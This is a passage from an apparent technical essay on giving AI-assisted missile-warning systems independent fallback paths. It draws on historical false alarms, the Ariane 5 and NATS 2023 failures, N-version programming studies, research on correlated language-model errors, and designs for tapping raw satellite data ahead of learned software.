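| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computers | Radar sites saw no attack | Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off; missile and bomber crews went on alert | NORAD moved testing to a separate $16 million facility |
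| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip wrote 2s into messages normally filled with zeros | Sensors showed nothing; the numbers were erratic and differed between posts | Bomber crews started engines; Pacific Command's airborne post took off | NORAD added a software check, which failed three days later |
| 6 June 1980 | The fault returned while NORAD ran the 3 June configuration on live lines | Sensors showed nothing; NORAD reported no confidence in the data | Bomber crews started engines again | NORAD switched to its backup unit, changed its messages and planned bypasses; SAC began comparing direct with processed data |
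| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system reported launches that had not happened | No visual confirmation; by Petrov's recollection, too few missiles for a real attack | A warning that may already have gone up the chain of command | Little reliable public information |

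## Finding what the AI path and its fallback share

A fallback for AI-assisted warning can depend on the same things as the primary path, just as NORAD's Mission Essential Backup Unit probably shared a communications segment with the main computer. Even a fallback with no learned software may stop when the primary path stops, or repeat its errors, because both use the same clock, database or update. Engineers look for these links through common-cause analysis, listing everything each path depends on before anyone treats the two as independent.

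### Drawing both paths

The analysis requires a large sheet of paper and people who know how the equipment runs today, which may differ from how the contract describes it.

1. Draw each path from the sensor to the person who decides. Include the switch or procedure that moves the crew from the primary path to the fallback, because both paths depend on it.
2. List what every part of each path needs: sensor, power, timing, network, software libraries, reference data, supplier, maintainers and operators. Then ask what those items need in turn. Two network cables may run through one router, and two routers may rely on the same cooling.
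3. Mark every item that both paths use, and write beside it whether its failure would cause a loss of service, a false alarm or a missed warning.
4. For each marked item, remove the sharing, duplicate the item or accept the risk in writing.

The note in step 3 helps set priorities. Items that can make both paths wrong in the same way should come first, even if they fail less often than items that can only cause a loss of service. A loss of service is obvious, but if a shared database wrongly lists a launch site as a harmless heat source, both paths may dismiss the same real launch, and their agreement will look like confirmation that no launch occurred.

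The table shows a finished inventory for an imaginary site, with all entries invented. The primary path has a learned filter, and the fallback is a rule-based tracker that works on raw detections.

| Both paths need | Where they meet | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The same infrared satellites feed both | Accept: radar reports reach the command post separately |
| Power | One supply for the building | Duplicate: a battery for the fallback's computer and display |
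| Timing | One receiver stamps the time on every detection | Duplicate: a separate clock, which staff compare with the first each day |
| Network | Two cables, one router | Duplicate: a second router of another make |
| Software library | The same routine turns satellite angles into map positions | Remove: another team writes a simpler routine from the equations |
| Reference data | One list of heat sources that are not missiles | Remove: the fallback ignores the list and shows more false detections |
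| Supplier | One contractor wrote both programs | Accept for two years: an outside team reviews each change |
| Maintainers | One team updates both on the same night | Remove: different staff update the fallback a week later |
| Operators | The same crew reads both displays | Accept: every officer also practises with the fallback alone |

Some of these decisions have drawbacks. Ignoring the list of heat sources gives the crew more to look at, so the site may prefer to keep the list and check it by hand. Duplicating an item helps only if the two copies are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A second battery is good protection against one wearing out, but a second copy of a program doesn't protect against a mistake in the program because both copies contain it.

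### Two copies of the same software

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), it carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software to measure its attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a "hot" standby, ready to take over immediately.

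Both units converted a value called horizontal bias from one number format to another. On Ariane 5's trajectory the value was too large for the new format, and the conversion caused an error. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error because the designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. The standby unit shut down first and the active unit almost immediately afterwards, although neither had a hardware fault.

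The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, where it had worked. They had found seven values that could cause this kind of error and protected the software against four. The project partners jointly agreed to leave the other three unprotected, but no reason was recorded in the source code, and the volume of documentation effectively hid the decision from outside reviewers. A written acceptance should therefore be easy to find and should state the conditions under which it holds. Here, a note that the margin applied only to Ariane 4 trajectories might have been enough. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would also have exposed the fault, but the testers had replaced both units with software models in the full flight simulations.

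The UK's air traffic system failed in much the same way on 28 August 2023. NATS, the company that runs it, used a program called FPRSA-R to convert incoming flight plans for its controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the primary and secondary systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software on the same hardware. An inventory of only power, network and buildings would have made the two systems look independent.

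At 08:32 a flight plan arrived for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The software had to find where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, and it selected DVL, the code for Deauville in France. It accepted the code because DVL also appeared in the airline's original plan, where it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. As a result, the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The primary system disconnected itself to keep bad data from the controllers. The secondary system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

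The message switch that fed the two systems then made recovery harder. It kept the plan that had triggered the failure at the front of its queue and resent it whenever engineers restored the connection. Engineers from the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, estimated that they found the solution within 30 minutes of NATS contacting them, but NATS had waited more than four hours to contact them. The primary and secondary systems therefore also both depended on the supplier's knowledge of how they connected. Automatic processing was out for six hours.

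Staff could still enter plans by hand, which did not depend on the failed software. This kept flying safe, and the review found no reports of safety incidents directly resulting from the failure. But they could enter only about 60 plans an hour, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. NATS estimated that restoring 80 per cent of normal capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff, and the panel agreed that this was not justified.

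The software had a long clean record, and NATS reported that it had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018. NATS argued that this combination of features would have been extremely difficult to predict. That argument is only partly convincing, because NATS's own design document had covered duplicate waypoint codes and the manufacturer had left the necessary logic out of the program. The clean record also did not show that the secondary system could take over if the primary's software failed. NATS told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to writing different programs for the two systems, and that it reserved this approach for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio.

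In both cases, the designers chose to have the software stop when something looked wrong. NATS defended that choice as the safest available. But after the Ariane loss, the board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*. The difference makes sense because air traffic managers can hold aircraft on the ground, whereas nobody can pause a rocket in flight. Missile warning is more like the rocket case, so a better design for it would set aside the input that caused the problem, mark the output as suspect and keep sending the remaining data.

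### What separate teams get wrong together

One remedy is to have different teams write the two programs. N-version programming extends this to several teams, who work separately from one specification, so that a vote among their programs can override any one team's mistake. How well it works depends on whether the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Graduate students and senior undergraduates at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a missile-launching decision. Each program had to pass a check on 200 typical inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs meant to resemble real use.

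Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. But several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

Using diverse programs lowered the failure rate, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that with three programs voting, the average failure rate fell to 4 in 100,000, about 18 times better than one program's 7 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, at least two of the three would have failed together on about 1.5 inputs in a million (3 × 0.0007²), nearly 500 times better than one program. A designer who had assumed independence would have underestimated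 the failure rate by a factor of about 27.

Many of the programs that failed together had different faults, in apparently unrelated parts of the code, that affected the same inputs. Every correlated failure involved programs from both universities, so copying between classmates cannot explain them. Similarly, a learned classifier and a hand-written tracker that share no code could both miss a launch at the edge of a satellite's view. The inventory should therefore include difficult inputs as well as shared parts.

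Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the programs were small classroom exercises, that 200 acceptance inputs were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed out that teams in a UCLA study of six programs had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

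Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was irrelevant, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also said they could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence, and argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and so left less room for diversity than their own six-page one. This is only their account, and the critics may make a stronger case in their own papers. But a NASA-led study of 20 programs also rejected independence, and John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it. In that study, groups of three programs voting together failed about twice as often as independence would predict, so the penalty can be much smaller than 27-fold.

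Another objection is more useful for missile warning. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, complained that the experiment counted a failure whenever most of the programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that cannot produce the required output has failed. Both points apply in a command post, where two paths that fail in different ways leave officers without a reliable warning but do not confirm a false report of an attack.

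N-version programming became less popular partly because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the idea again, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. But if the same model writes every version, the versions are not independently written.

### Dependencies that come with AI

An AI path and its fallback can share things that do not appear on a wiring diagram, such as training data. Two models that learned from the same archive of past launches will have the same gaps, such as a missile type that nobody had observed when the archive was made. A fallback without learned components can also have these gaps if engineers used the same archive to set its thresholds.

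Two suppliers may also have built their products on the same base model, a large general-purpose model that a company adapts to a particular task. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the models. A buyer should require each supplier to name the base model, its version and the main sources of training data.

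Shared labels are easier to overlook. Engineers need examples marked "real launch" or "false track" to adjust and test a fallback, and the easiest source is the primary model's own output. If the primary model wrongly marked a real launch as a false track, the test will count the same mistake by the fallback as correct. The problem is worse if the archive keeps only the tracks that the primary model passed, because the missed launch will not be in the test at all.

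The nearest evidence on this comes from another part of the study by Kim and colleagues, in which one language model graded the answers of others. It overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it could not credit correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. A fallback could therefore be marked wrong for catching launches that the primary misses. People should label at least the test set, using evidence from outside the primary path, such as radar tracks or a country's later announcement of a missile test.

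AI tools that write code, change settings or install patches can put the same fault into both paths even if the paths share nothing else. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear plant control, Bye (2026) notes that maintenance can leave hidden faults in a plant, and that using AI in design may add more if the models' assumptions are wrong. Bye also asks whether AI will bring common-cause failures that nobody has thought of yet. The question isn't based on data, but it is a reason to repeat the inventory after every major change.

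*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), suggests considering whether a tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. For a warning system, a simple precaution is to keep AI tools away from the fallback altogether. If that is impractical, the site can use a different tool for each path, have a person review every change to the fallback, and record which tool changed what. The regulators also warn of common-cause failure when several reactor sites use the same AI system. Command posts that run the same model face a similar risk, and a telephone call between them would not provide an independent assessment.

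### How often different models make the same mistake

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a second learned model from another company, which may look like an affordable fallback, would be much less independent than it appears. These measurements concern language models, not missile-warning software.

Kim and colleagues, whose study is again the largest, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. On that second set, having the same developer added only about 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement, so buying from a different company would remove only part of the overlap. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even if they came from different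 developers and had different architectures. Replacing both models with more accurate ones could therefore reduce the total number of errors while increasing the share they have in common.

Voting among models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but that figure overstates their ability, since with 15 models one may pick the right option by luck.

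*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from other research. The questions there may have been less surprising, and a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

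Models' confidence does not seem to help find the mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. But the comparison covered only 46 questions, and some results were not statistically significant.

None of these studies shows how often two infrared track classifiers would miss the same launch. Legal questions and missile tracks have little in common, and a small classifier built from a few dozen track features is a different kind of software from a language model. But real launches are rare, so two warning models may well have been trained on many of the same ones. Until someone measures their joint errors, a second learned model should count as a shared item in the inventory, though it may still be useful as an extra check.

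### What a shared cause costs

A cause of failure shared by both paths adds to missed warnings, just as a faulty shared processor adds to false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the primary path fails on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when it must report a launch correctly. The cruder fallback fails on one in 100. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in 100,000.

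Now add a shared cause, such as a faulty update, that disables both on 2 demands in 10,000. With *p* and *f* for the separate failure rates of the primary and the fallback, and *c* for the shared cause, the probability of joint failure is

P = c + (1 − c)pf = 0.0002 + 0.9998 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00021

This is 21 times the figure for independent paths. If the two original failure rates already include the shared cause, the result is almost the same, about 0.000208. The fallback then fails about one in five times when the primary has failed, but only one in 100 times overall.

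| Case | Joint failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| Independent paths | 1 |
| Shared cause added | 21 |
| Shared cause, with a fallback ten times better | 20.1 |
| Shared cause halved, with the original fallback | 11 |

Halving the chance of a shared-cause failure cuts joint failures by about 48 per cent, and might only require updating the two paths on different nights. Making the fallback ten times more reliable would probably be expensive and cuts joint failures by only about 4 per cent.

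Whether improving the fallback or reducing the shared cause prevents more joint failures depends on how common the shared cause is. If it affected only one demand in a million, a fallback that failed a tenth as often would cut joint failures by about 82 per cent, while halving the frequency of the shared cause would cut them by less than 5 per cent. With these failure rates, the two improvements are equally effective when the shared cause affects about 1.8 demands in 100,000.

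Nobody is likely to know the rate of a shared cause that precisely. Testers would need about 300,000 demands without a joint failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. At roughly five real launches a month, the number implied by the Space Force's figures, that would take 5,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes more generally that experiments cannot justify assuming independence between separately written programs when the required reliability is extremely high. For learned software, the first number in the calculation is also in doubt, because the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component within a system.

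Recorded and simulated launches can provide many more trials, but they may omit the same cases the programmers overlooked. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. A reviewer should treat any claimed rate for a shared cause as an assumption and try several values to see whether the decision changes. If a value as low as 2 in 100,000 is hard to defend, removing shared items is the safer choice.

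## Building a path to the sensor data that bypasses the learned software

The surest way to keep a fallback path from depending on learned software is to copy the sensor data before that software processes it. The designer must choose how early to take the copy. Each stage of processing makes the data smaller and easier to read, but can also discard evidence of a launch.

### Where to tap the data

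A designer can tap infrared data at four stages on the way to the command post: the signal, the detections, the tracks and the event report. The signal is a brightness value for every pixel in every frame. Software produces an event report from any track that looks like a missile, giving a launch point, a time and a predicted impact area. Radar data follow the same sequence, starting from echoes instead of pixels.

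The table shows what each stage offers, using an invented sensor that produces one frame a second, with a million 16-bit pixels per frame. The example assumes 500 detections a frame at 128 bits each, 20 live tracks at 500 bits each, and a 2,000-bit report.

| Stage | Data to send | What a person or simple program can still check | Faults it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 16 million bits a second | Whether the sensor works and points correctly, using known hot spots such as gas flares; whether anything bright is at a given place | Sensor, calibration, clock, downlink and decryption |
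| Detection | 64,000 bits a second | Whether points persist and line up when someone plots them on a map | Also a bad background estimate or threshold, which can lose a faint launch |
| Track | 10,000 bits a second | Whether speed, heading and launch point are plausible | Also wrongly joined detections, and any filter that deletes tracks |
| Event report | 2,000 bits an event | Whether another source agrees | All the faults above, plus wrong classification |

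The best place for the tap is usually the latest stage that no learned component has altered, because later data are easier to send and to read. If the learned filter works on tracks, as Northrop's does, the fallback can use detections or unfiltered tracks. If learned software also picks out the detections, the fallback must use the signal. In its announcement about SciTec's FORGE software, Firefly Aerospace does not specify which steps are learned. Until a designer finds out, the cautious choice is the signal, which in this example needs 250 times the bandwidth of detections.

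### How a detector works without learning

A conventional detector applies rules that an engineer can read and check by hand. A typical one works in four steps:

1. **Subtract the background.** The program keeps a running average of each pixel's recent brightness and subtracts it from the new value. Warm ground and steady cloud cancel out, but a new flame does not. The program has to line the frames up first, because a shift of one pixel along a bright cloud edge leaves a residue that can look like a flame. It also stops updating the average wherever it has just found something. Otherwise a slowly climbing missile would become part of its own background.
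2. **Apply a threshold.** A fixed threshold uses the same cut-off everywhere. An adaptive threshold is a multiple of the local noise, so it rises over glinting cloud and falls over dark ocean. This keeps the number of false detections steady, but a launch seen against bright cloud has to be brighter to register.
3. **Require persistence.** The program discards a detection unless others follow it in nearby pixels over the next few frames.
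4. **Fit a trajectory.** The program tests whether the detections follow a path that a missile could fly, and estimates where that path ends.

A calculation shows why the third step matters. Assume that the noise follows a bell curve and that each pixel and frame is independent. A threshold of four standard deviations then produces a false detection in about one pixel in 32,000, or p = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. That is some 32 false detections in every frame of a million pixels. Now require three detections in consecutive frames, each within one pixel of the last. Each new detection can fall in any of nine pixels, so the expected number of false chains per frame is

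10⁶ × p × 9p × 9p ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁶

At one frame per second, that is one false chain every four and a half days. Real clutter is much harder to remove because sunlit cloud edges, unlike random noise, persist from frame to frame.

The trajectory fit is simplest after the engine stops. Above the atmosphere, only gravity acts on the missile, so six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, determine the rest of its path. The program finds the six values that best match the measurements and checks how large the remaining errors are. A satellite also moves under gravity alone, but its path does not come down. While the engine is burning, the program has to compare the track with the acceleration of known boosters and estimate how fast the missile will be going when the engine cuts out.

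A single infrared satellite measures direction but not distance, so the fit needs a second satellite or a radar. Hayes (2026) notes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that, under US Strategic Command's rules for missile-warning operations, an area counted as fully covered for regional warning only if two satellites could see all of it from different angles.

A simple program using a rough fit could answer the most important question, whether a missile will reach North America, but it could not identify the base the missile was aimed at. On the most fuel-efficient arc of 9,000 kilometres, ignoring air resistance, the Earth's rotation and the height at which the engine cuts out, a missile needs a speed of about 7 kilometres a second. A 1 per cent error in that speed moves the predicted impact by roughly 360 kilometres.

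### Where the simple detector does worse

Faint objects are the most serious weakness. With the same threshold of four standard deviations and a rule requiring detections in three frames out of five, an object whose average signal is five standard deviations above the background passes 97 per cent of the time. An object at three standard deviations passes only 3 per cent of the time. A three-minute boost phase contains 36 separate groups of five frames, so the program would still find the fainter object about two times in three, but possibly after much of the warning time had gone.

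Engineers can recover some of this loss without machine learning by using track-before-detect, which adds up the signal along each possible path and applies the threshold to the total. Over five frames, a signal at three standard deviations adds up to 6.7 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. But there are many paths to check. If an object can move to any of nine pixels between frames, each starting pixel leads to 6,561 paths over five frames, or 6.6 billion for the whole image.

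A learned detector can combine many weak clues, such as how a flame brightens, flickers and moves, so it may accept fainter signals without swamping the crew with false alarms. The size of that advantage on real warning data isn't public, and it depends on how closely a new missile resembles those in the training data. A threshold responds to anything bright that persists, including a missile type nobody has seen before.

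Manoeuvring weapons cause a different problem, because a hypersonic glider that turns inside the atmosphere does not follow the gravity-only path that the program fits. The program may drop the track or predict the wrong impact point. Loosening the fit keeps the glider's track but admits more false ones. A better compromise is to keep any persistent track on the screen, show its current heading, and omit the predicted impact point when the fit is poor.

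Closely spaced missiles can merge into one detection, so the simple detector may report three missiles when there are six. Their tracks can also swap when they cross. These errors are tolerable in a fallback, since its main job is to show whether an attack is under way. Missing a faint launch is less tolerable, so a designer who can afford to address only one of these weaknesses should choose that one.

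How well a simple detector works also depends on the satellite's orbit. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, stays over the same part of the Earth and sees much the same background in every frame. Low satellites move quickly over the ground. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a review of the new low-orbit programme, lists separating a target from the background as one of the difficulties that this speed creates. A running average of each pixel is of little use when the scene under it keeps changing, so simple detection is harder on the low-orbit satellites that the United States is now adding.

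### Routing the copy

Once the stage is settled, the copy needs a route to the command post that the primary path cannot block or alter.

1. **Split the feed where it arrives.** The split belongs at the receiving station, after decryption and before any learned software. A stalled processor on one branch must not be able to hold up the other.
2. **Make each branch one-way.** A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, for example a fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. With a diode on each branch, neither processor can send a bad update or a command back to the split, or through it to the other processor. The receiver cannot ask for a missing block either, so the sender numbers the blocks, adds a check code and sends each one more than once.
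3. **Process the data on site.** The fallback's computer sits at the receiving station, with its own power supply and clock. If the long-distance network fails, the station can still tell whether there has been a launch.
4. **Use a separate display.** The fallback's screen needs its own cable and its own drawing software. In June 1980 NORAD could see that there was no attack because its displays did not depend on the faulty multiplexer.
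5. **Send results over separate communications.** The invented sensor's detections need only 64,000 bits a second, which a slow link can carry. An officer could read an event report over the telephone.

A data diode does not check the data it carries, so it would have let through the flight plan that stopped both of NATS's computers in 2023. The fallback therefore also needs to set aside any input it cannot read and continue with the rest.

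However the data is routed, both branches use the same satellite and antenna, and usually the same decryption equipment. A second antenna with its own receiver would give each branch a separate antenna and separate decryption equipment. A site that cannot afford one should record these shared components as accepted risks.

### What Strategic Command's instruction describes

Strategic Command issued its instruction in September 2011 and released a redacted version in 2018. Hayes acknowledges that newer rules may have replaced it, but he considers the main design just as relevant today. The instruction describes most of the physical parts of an independent path. Its designers prepared for damage and breakdown much more than for software that keeps running but produces wrong results.

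Relay ground stations received the satellite data and passed them on. Hayes lists stations in Colorado, at Menwith Hill in England and on Guam, along with a Survivable Relay Ground Station that had a dedicated link to the Survivable Mission Control Station, one of the processing sites. The main control station was at Buckley, Colorado. Two sites could process data and release reports at the same time, though only one could be "prime". Lockheed Martin's *SBIRS Fact Sheet* describes a similar arrangement for the later system, with primary and backup control stations, relay stations, and normal, survivable and endurable operating modes. A relay station is a natural place to split off the bypass path, because the data arrive there before central processing. Hayes does not indicate that the two control stations ran different programs, so the second site may have been a copy of the first.

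Reports then travelled to users by a fast path and a slower one built to survive an attack. The warning centre normally received the fast copy first, and its software deleted the slow one as a duplicate. Sending two copies protects well against a broken link but not against a wrong report, because both paths carry the same message. The centre's software could also mistake an independent fallback's report for another copy of the primary's and delete it before anyone had read it. A fallback should therefore give its messages a separate source label and keep them out of duplicate removal.

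The clearest example of local processing was the Joint Tactical Ground Station, or JTAGS. Detachments in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan could each receive data directly from up to three Defense Support Program satellites and process it on site, without waiting for data from Colorado. A fault in the central processor would therefore not have affected their data. But the Space Force has retired those satellites, as Albon reported, and the 2011 instruction cannot show whether a station overseas can do the same with their successors.

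JTAGS also belonged to the regional warning system run by Strategic Command. Missiles fired within a region arrive so quickly that, for regional warning, commanders preferred speed to certainty and accepted "the increased likelihood of false event reports". Warning of an attack on the United States had to be unambiguous. A designer could use a regional station's detections as a fallback for the national system, but would need to apply a stricter threshold, because the station's own release rules would produce more false alarms.

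The instruction planned for two more serious failures. If data lines or the Cheyenne Mountain computers stopped working, sensor sites would use a procedure called "voice tell", passing their reports to the warning centre by voice in a fixed format. If the main and survivable control stations both lost all ability to process and send warnings, a contingency mission would take over, with its own rules for releasing and classifying reports. Hayes notes that the censors removed the details of how this mission would work.

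Both procedures began when equipment stopped working. A learned filter could hide a launch while all the equipment kept running, so neither procedure would begin. Voice tell could still be a very good fallback for AI-assisted warning, since a telephone call needs almost no bandwidth and avoids the central computers. But officers would need authority to request it while the main system was still running, and the sensor site would need to form its report without learned software.

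### What FORGE changes

The present satellites make it possible to tap the sensor data before learned software processes it. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System* fact sheet, current as of March 2023, the SBIRS sensors send raw data to the ground, where the observed scene can be processed, along with events detected on board. Buckley Space Force Base's fact sheet attributes on-board detection only to the sensors in geosynchronous orbit, and says that those in highly elliptical orbits, which cover the far north, also send raw data. The geosynchronous satellite has five separate downlinks for its mission data. A fallback that uses this satellite can start from the raw signal and use the on-board detections as another source.

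The ground system is losing some of the separation that it used to have by accident. In Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who manages the missile-warning ground programmes, explains that older systems often kept each kind of data separate and that FORGE will process all of it centrally. FORGE is due to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which runs the round-the-clock warning mission, by early 2027.

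The plan for radar is more worrying. Sodders reports that FORGE will in future take in data from ground sensors such as the Upgraded Early Warning Radars, and Medeiros describes matching a satellite detection with a radar track inside the system. If commanders received radar reports only through FORGE, both kinds of evidence used for dual phenomenology would pass through one program. Nothing in the announcement indicates that the radars' existing links to the command posts will close. Keeping those links would be one of the cheapest safeguards, since they already exist.

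FORGE's design could also make a fallback easier to build, because FORGE is a government-owned framework that can run different companies' applications. A contractor could add a rule-based detector without building a new ground station. That detector would be a useful cross-check on the learned software, but it would not be an independent path. It would share the framework's hardware, security software and updates with SciTec's application, so one bad update to the framework could stop both. Even a tap at the antenna might come from the same programme office, because Space Systems Command counts relay ground stations among the four parts of the FORGE programme.

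### When the satellite sends only results

All these taps require raw data to reach the ground. The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon organisation that buys satellites in batches called tranches, is building a low-orbit constellation that sends down processed data instead. According to GAO, an on-board processor takes the sensor's raw images, picks out possible missiles and forms two-dimensional tracks, which record each object's position, motion and brightness. It then converts each track to a standard message and sends that to the ground. Any launch the processor misses is therefore absent from the data the ground receives. GAO's description does not make clear whether any of the on-board steps are learned, but a ground-based fallback could not undo them in either case.

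On the ground, each satellite maker's system receives tracks from its satellites and relays them to a common system called SUPERNOVA. SUPERNOVA sends these two-dimensional tracks to users and also combines views from several satellites into three-dimensional tracks. A fallback could take the two-dimensional tracks before they reach SUPERNOVA and find each missile's position by simple triangulation. Using tracks from different makers would add some diversity, and the agency has bought its first operational satellites from both L3Harris and Northrop Grumman. The makers' processors may still miss the same faint objects, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

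Checking what happened before the track stage requires some raw data on the ground. There are three ways to get it there without sending every frame, and they suit different failures. The figures below are again for the invented sensor, with a spare link of one million bits a second.

**Continuous samples.** The satellite always sends a small part of the raw image, say a different random 1 per cent of the pixels each second. This takes 160,000 bits a second and is a good way to notice a failing sensor or drifting calibration, but a poor way to catch a particular launch. During a three-minute boost, the sample would include the missile at least once 84 per cent of the time, but three times or more only 27 per cent of the time. Those frames would rarely be consecutive, so there would be almost no usable data for the persistence test.

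An operator can request the raw data for a small patch of the image around a reported launch. Thirty frames of a patch 64 pixels square come to about two million bits, which the link can carry in two seconds. This works very well for checking an alarm, but it does little when the software misses a launch, because without an alarm nobody knows which patch to request.

**Stored buffers.** The satellite keeps its most recent raw frames and overwrites the oldest. GAO notes that a satellite in low orbit can observe one small area for only about ten minutes. Ten minutes of full images would fill 1.2 gigabytes. If a radar detected a missile that the satellites had not reported, an operator could download only the part of each stored frame that shows the launch area. Three minutes of those images would take 12 seconds to send. The whole buffer would take two hours and forty minutes, which is too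 slow for a crew deciding whether an attack is real but would suit engineers investigating a fault.

Storage and requests work well together, but both still depend on another source to indicate where to look. Only the sample covers every area, and it is too sparse. To fill this gap, the satellite needs a simple detector that runs on its own chip beside the main processor and sends its own list of detections. At 64,000 bits a second, the list would need less than half the bandwidth of the 1 per cent sample. The detector would be hard to repair in orbit, and in low orbit it would face a moving background, which simple detectors handle badly. Even so, it is probably the best protection against a launch that on-board learned software has hidden.

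There is some evidence that the satellites could send raw data. A Space Development Agency official told GAO that the Tranche 0 demonstration satellites had tracked a short-range ballistic missile through its flight and then transmitted raw data to the ground. This does not show that operational satellites keep a buffer, or that a warning crew could request its contents in time.

Anyone who wanted such a feature would need to ask for it early. The agency plans to award a new tranche every two years and replace each satellite after about five years, so a requirement missed in one tranche could go into the next one. In December 2025 it reported contracts for 72 tracking satellites in Tranche 3, which it plans to begin launching in 2029. But the military commands that would use the satellites told GAO they had too little insight into how the agency sets its requirements.

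The question is most pressing over the Arctic, which land-based missiles would cross from Russia to the United States. ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities* reports that the Space Force requested no fiscal 2027 money for two planned polar warning satellites because low- and medium-orbit satellites will cover the region. A House committee responded by authorising $415 million to continue the work. GAO describes the polar satellites' programme as similar in architecture to existing systems. If that similarity extends to the raw downlink, cancelling the two satellites would leave future crews with less raw data from the north, even if the replacement satellites detect more.

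### What nuclear plants can teach

Bye describes a nuclear plant as having normal controls and a separate safety loop that shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Engineers have traditionally secured the safety loop through diversity, analogue backup and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. He writes that if AI is added to the normal controls, the case for the plant's safety can rest on the traditional system rather than on the AI.

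An American rule for pressurised-water reactors requires backup equipment that starts emergency cooling water and stops the turbine if the normal shutdown system fails. The backup may share sensors with the normal system, but from the sensor output to the device that acts, it must be diverse from that system and independent of it. The arrangement here is very similar, with two processing paths using the same satellites, so the rule supports splitting the paths as near to the sensor as possible.

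The paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC applies the same thinking to AI. The regulators suggest that deploying the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, so that unknown failures cannot cause harm, may be effective in many applications. Engineers can list the ways a simple device fails but cannot yet do this for a neural network. The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, so a warning-system designer can use its reasoning but cannot cite it as a standard that the fallback has met.

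They also propose using conventional software to limit what the AI can do. If every output within those limits is safe, people do not have to trust the AI itself. A learned track filter could sensibly be allowed to label a track as doubtful or move it down the list, but not to delete it.

The comparison fails on the most important point, because a warning system has no safe state equivalent to a reactor shutdown. An unnecessary shutdown costs money and somewhat strains the plant, but it leaves the reactor safer, so engineers can set the simple system to shut it down whenever there is doubt. A warning system that stays silent when in doubt may miss an attack, and one that reports an attack when in doubt may help start a war. Because no fixed output is safe, no limit on the AI's outputs can make the final judgement safe.

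Reactor protection also relies on a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, with limits that engineers can calculate in advance. Missile warning has no comparable brightness limit above which a point of light must be a missile. The simple detector will make its own mistakes in ordinary use, whereas a well-designed reactor trip seldom does.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

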